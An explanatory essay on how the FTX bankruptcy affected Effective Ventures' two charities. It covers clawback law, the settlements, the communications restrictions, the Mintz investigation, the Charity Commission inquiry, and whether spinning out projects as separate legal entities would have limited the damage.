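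The cause of the claim would matter too. If it arose from a CEA conference, the trustees could argue that compensation was a cost of CEA's work and pay it from CEA's restricted fund. That fund held £7.0 million in June 2024, so a £5 million payment would have taken most of CEA's British budget. EV UK similarly paid its settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate from ring-fenced money. A claim about a trustee decision would be harder to assign to one project, so EV UK would probably pay it from general funds first.

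Restricted funds would have only partly protected the other projects, even if creditors could not claim the money. If EV UK had become insolvent, 80,000 Hours might still have had £6.1 million reserved for its work, but its British staff would have had an insolvent employer, and 80,000 Hours could not have paid them without the cooperation of whoever had taken charge of EV UK. Its American money would have been safer, because the legal separation that had left EV UK paying for Atlas also meant that EV US did not owe EV UK's debts.

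## Why one legal entity mattered after FTX collapsed

FTX and its affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Both EV charities had received FTX money that year, and two of EV UK's trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. The boards' later case for separating the projects comes down to four steps:

1. A claim over money given to one project is a claim against the whole charity.
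2. Defending the charity therefore restricts every project.
3. A large charity with varied projects attracts more claims than a small one.
4. Separate legal entities would therefore have contained the damage.

The events after FTX collapsed in November 2022 are good evidence that one project's donor can cause trouble for every other project in the same legal entity. They are weaker evidence that larger entities attract more legal claims. Making the projects separate legal entities would have protected only those that had taken no money from FTX.

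### How clawback works

When an American company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate collect what they can for its creditors. They can recover some of the payments the company made before it failed, a power called clawback. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing.

The estate can recover money on two grounds, which ABI's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* calls actual and constructive fraud. To prove actual fraud, the estate needs clear and convincing evidence that the company intended to cheat its creditors. Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. The estate typically has to show that the company was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value for its money, and it only has to show that this is more likely than not.

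A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money only up to the value of what it gave in return, according to SBLI, a bankruptcy law institute. Suppose FTX paid a supplier $1 million for computers worth $1 million and gave another $1 million to a charity. The supplier can keep its payment because FTX's creditors can sell the computers. The charity gave FTX nothing in return, so its good faith does not protect any of the money, even if it spent the money well.

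Congress passed an amendment in 1998 that gave charities some protection for good-faith donations, as vLex's *Section 6.35 Immunity for Charitable Gifts* describes. But the statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, defines a charitable contribution as a gift from a "natural person" (a human being), so grants from FTX's companies and its foundation did not qualify.

### Two settlements

EV UK told its regulator, the Charity Commission, about FTX's bankruptcy on 19 November 2022. At the time, it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The trustees ring-fenced this money and obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency, which protects people from prosecution for dealing with money they suspect is criminal. EV UK later agreed to return $4,246,503.

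EV US had received much more than EV UK. Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, reported that FTX had asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve its settlement with EV US. According to Robinson's *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023), the two charities paid a total of $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Subtracting EV UK's share leaves $22.54 million for EV US.

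EV US had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, but the estate gave up its claim to that money. In a forum discussion started by Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, a commenter explained that these payments fell outside the two-year window. Bankruptcy estates can also use state laws, which often reach back four years, but the commenter thought the 2018 payments were too old even for those. It would also have been harder to show that Alameda, FTX's sister trading firm, was already insolvent in 2018.

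The commenter's best guess was that EV US had no workable defence for the 2022 payments and traded full repayment for the release of the older claims. EV US may also have wanted to avoid the publicity of a court fight to keep FTX's money.

Most of the money that EV US repaid had been for CEA and Longview, and $2.5 million had been for the Atlas Fellowship. Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of EA Funds, had received about $750,000 each. The estate's claim was against EV US, not these projects. At the end of June 2022, EV US had £44.4 million (about $54 million) for all its work. The settlement was about two-fifths of that.

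The uninvolved projects did not have to pay. According to Robinson's announcement, all the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from a donor who supported this use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy, but EV did not name one. Without a willing donor, EV US might have had to use general funds or argue over whether creditors could reach restricted funds.

EV UK did not owe EV US's $22.54 million debt, although the two charities shared projects, staff and a name. This supports the boards' view that separate legal entities can keep one organisation from being liable for another's debt.

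### The communications policy

In November and December 2022, staff and board members throughout EV needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. EV relaxed the policy a little in late December. From February 2023 the policy applied only to comments on EV's legal structure and relationship with FTX, and EV later narrowed it further.

EV's lawyers had warned that the estate could use public statements against the charities. Even establishing how much FTX money EV had was hard at first, because staff had to work out which charity held the money, how much the projects had spent, whether payments from Alameda counted, and what had happened to grants that FTX had promised but not paid.

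A project that spoke about FTX would get the benefit, but every project would share the legal risk. CEA, which runs the movement's forum, might have thought the risk worth taking. A project that rarely dealt with the public had little to gain from CEA's openness, yet its money was also at risk because it was held in the same charity. If CEA had been an independent organisation, it could have made the decision for itself.

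Asking permission also had drawbacks. One project leader wanted to comment on a controversial issue but gave up after someone at EV refused permission. The leader was later unsure whether the comments would have done any good, and did not feel able to publish an account of what happened without consulting colleagues.

The shared structure does not explain all of the silence. William MacAskill tried several times to publish a statement on FTX, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against it, partly because an investigation was under way. Robinson thought a personal lawyer would probably have given the same advice, though someone weighing only their own risk might have decided to speak anyway.

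Legal privilege made the policy harder to relax. Privilege lets an organisation keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court, but sharing them can destroy the protection. EV's managers had to learn what each charity could tell its own staff, what it could tell the other charity, and how the rules differed between the two countries. Privilege covers less in Britain than in the United States, but Americans sue more readily. Advice that the charities shared might therefore have had only the weaker British protection, even in an American lawsuit.

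This problem came from running the same projects through two charities, so a project that becomes independent could face it again if it sets up its own charity in each country.

Robinson thought EV should have prioritized understanding privilege much sooner. When managers pressed their outside lawyers, they often found that the advice had been too broad. In Robinson's view, the policy confused people in the movement and damaged their trust in its leaders, but it may also have prevented lawsuits. Robinson remained unsure whether adopting it was a mistake.

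Because the projects shared liability, EV also set rules about donors for all of them. It began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 to any project, and kept a list of people whose money no project could accept. As a result, at least one project decided not to approach a potential donor. Robinson doubted that these checks would have exposed FTX, since finding the fraud would have taken at least an expert audit.

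### The Mintz investigation and the excluded trustees

EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. It finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that any trustee, employee or project leader at EV knew about the fraud. The legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000, and the work also took a great deal of staff time.

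The boards wanted to know the facts in case the estate sued, and to find out whether anyone at EV should lose a position of influence. EV UK also wanted to show its regulator that it was looking for its own mistakes. EV published little beyond the conclusion, because the details could have revealed what people had said in confidence or caused EV to lose its legal privilege. The finding leaves open whether people at EV should have been more wary of Sam Bankman-Fried, and Robinson acknowledged in the announcement that knowledge of the crime was not the only concern.

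Sharing a legal entity may have saved money. Several projects had taken FTX grants, and each might have needed its own investigation if it had been an independent charity.

After FTX collapsed, the other trustees excluded Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking programme, the Future Fund, from discussions about FTX. On the boards as of January 2023, that left three of EV UK's five trustees and two of EV US's three directors, since Beckstead sat on both boards. These few people were responsible for every project, including those with no connection to FTX. The exclusions also contributed to later departures from the boards.

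### The Charity Commission inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022. Such an inquiry lets the Commission demand documents and answers, and it can lead to trustees being replaced. An inquiry is not an accusation, and the Commission said at the start that it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees.

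The inquiry covered the risk to EV UK's assets and whether the trustees were meeting their duty to protect them. It also covered how they governed the charity, including their relationships with funders and handling of conflicts of interest. EV US was outside the Commission's jurisdiction.

In its report of May 2024, the Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX Foundation's grants, or that any trustee had acted against EV UK's interests. But it found weaknesses in the charity's procedures:

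- Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Neither trustees nor staff had formal training in recognising conflicts.
- It was not always clear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for EV UK or for the FTX Foundation.
- EV UK had financial policies, but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022.
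- Its safeguarding policies, which the trustees revised during the inquiry, still needed some strengthening. The trustees had reported a past incident involving a former trustee, which took place before that person joined the board.

Any charity could have had most of these weaknesses. A charity with one project can easily forget to ask new trustees about their other roles, and many charities have trustees with ties to donors. The shared structure spread the consequences further. If Beckstead and MacAskill had sat only on CEA's board, for example, their conflicts would have been a problem for CEA and not for ten other projects.

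The financial weakness owed more to the structure, because each new project brought another budget and another set of donors to look after.

The Commission gave the trustees formal advice in January 2024, but by then EV had made most of its reforms. Board members now had to declare their interests when they joined and disclose any conflict when they voted. Robinson worried slightly that they had begun to recuse themselves too often, which could deprive small boards of useful opinions and votes.

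### Whether size attracts claims

Robinson argued that a large, varied charity can expect more lawsuits because it has more money to pay a claimant and its many activities give more people a possible reason to sue.

A court-appointed examiner found that FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post by Molly from Open Philanthropy's legal team. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. By the time of the post, FTX had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. That total probably included EV's $26.8 million, which would be nearly two-fifths of it.

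But the lawyers ranked charities by the donations they had received, not by their total wealth, so CEA and Longview would still have been priorities as independent organisations. Giving What We Can would have been a smaller target, although Molly knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had been sent clawback letters.

EV's structure combined several claims into one, which was convenient for the estate. According to the discussion that Habryka started, FTX's lawyers told the court that it would have been uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of grants passed on by EV US. The case is not a real test of whether running a variety of activities attracts lawsuits, because FTX's claim was about gifts, not anything the projects had done.

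### Why the boards decided to close EV

In November 2023, the boards decided to spin out the projects, and Robinson announced the decision the next month along with the settlements. Moving the projects while the FTX claim was open would have been risky, because if a charity gives away assets when it faces a large debt, its creditors may try to recover them from the new owner.

Most of the projects wanted to leave. The boards expected independence to make the movement more resilient, since a lawsuit, scandal or funding crisis at one project would no longer automatically involve the rest. Each project would also be a smaller target and have a board that could give it more attention.

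The projects had also proved hard to govern with one set of rules. Some made grants, but most did not, and some spoke publicly as part of effective altruism while others avoided the label. EV had never told new projects how much risk it would accept, so its rules after FTX surprised them. The compromises left different projects unhappy for different reasons.

The boards and executives did not think that leaving EV would make the projects much less effective, though Robinson accepted that running their own operations would be a burden, especially for the smaller projects. Reforming EV was possible, but Robinson thought it would be better for someone to start a new sponsor, given EV's reputation and its two sets of boards and chief executives.

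### Would separate charities have done better?

Separate charities that had taken FTX money also faced clawbacks. *BERI returns all FTX funds* reports that BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, gave back everything it had received. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) covers two settlements worth about $21 million in total. Evolve Bank's was $12.77 million, so the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's was about $8 million.

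Others ended up in court. The FTX estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, several of them against non-profits and political committees, according to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry. White's *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for suing grantees fell that month. Anyone the estate had not sued by then and who had not agreed to extend the deadline was probably safe from new claims in the United States. A reader pointed out that other countries might allow more time.

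One of these disputes involved another fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). FTX had given about $4 million for Lightcone, which CFAR sponsored, and Lightcone had spent almost all of it before the collapse. FTX rejected Lightcone's settlement offer. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists both CFAR and Lightcone as defendants. Any unrelated projects hosted by CFAR would also have belonged to a charity that FTX was suing.

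Being separate legal entities would have helped the EV projects that had taken no FTX money, because they would have faced no claim and could have decided for themselves what to say in public. The projects that had taken FTX money would still have owed the same amount, and some might have been worse off.

One reason is the cost of lawyers. Suppose the estate demands $40,000 from a small charity and a bankruptcy lawyer charges $1,000 an hour. Forty hours of work would cost as much as the claim, so the charity might pay even if it had a good defence. A large sponsor can spread legal costs across its projects. But separate organisations can also share some legal help. For example, Open Philanthropy's lawyers put together resources for charities affected by the bankruptcy.

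An independent project would also have had no shared reserve. When the Atlas Fellowship's American money became unavailable, EV UK's general fund paid the fellowship's British costs. If Atlas's British operation had been a separate entity, it would have had to find another donor or leave its bills unpaid. But this protection depended on the same pooling that the boards wanted to end.

*More centralisation*, a forum post, argues for fewer, bigger organisations in effective altruism but calls concentrated legal risk the biggest drawback. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* argues that sponsorship suits new and small organisations best, partly because they lose less from its restrictions.

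Robinson also saw a continuing need for well-run sponsors. Some project leaders said during the crisis that joining EV had been the right choice, and outside organisations were still asking to join. But Robinson thought established projects such as Longview and the Centre for the Governance of AI had very little to gain from sharing a legal entity.

A sponsor can also put each project into a limited company that the sponsor owns, known in the United States as Model L. The company takes on most of the project's liabilities, while the sponsor can still provide finance staff, lawyers and oversight. If EV had used this model, and FTX had paid its grants directly to those companies, the estate would have had a claim against the companies that received money and probably not against the others. The boards' argument about legal risk therefore applies much less to sharing an operations team than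 to sharing a legal entity.

Under Model L, the sponsor owns each project's company and can usually choose who runs it, so the model would not have addressed the criticism that EV's boards had too much power. EV could have reduced that concern by giving each project more say over board appointments, but FTX's estate would still have had a claim against the whole charity.
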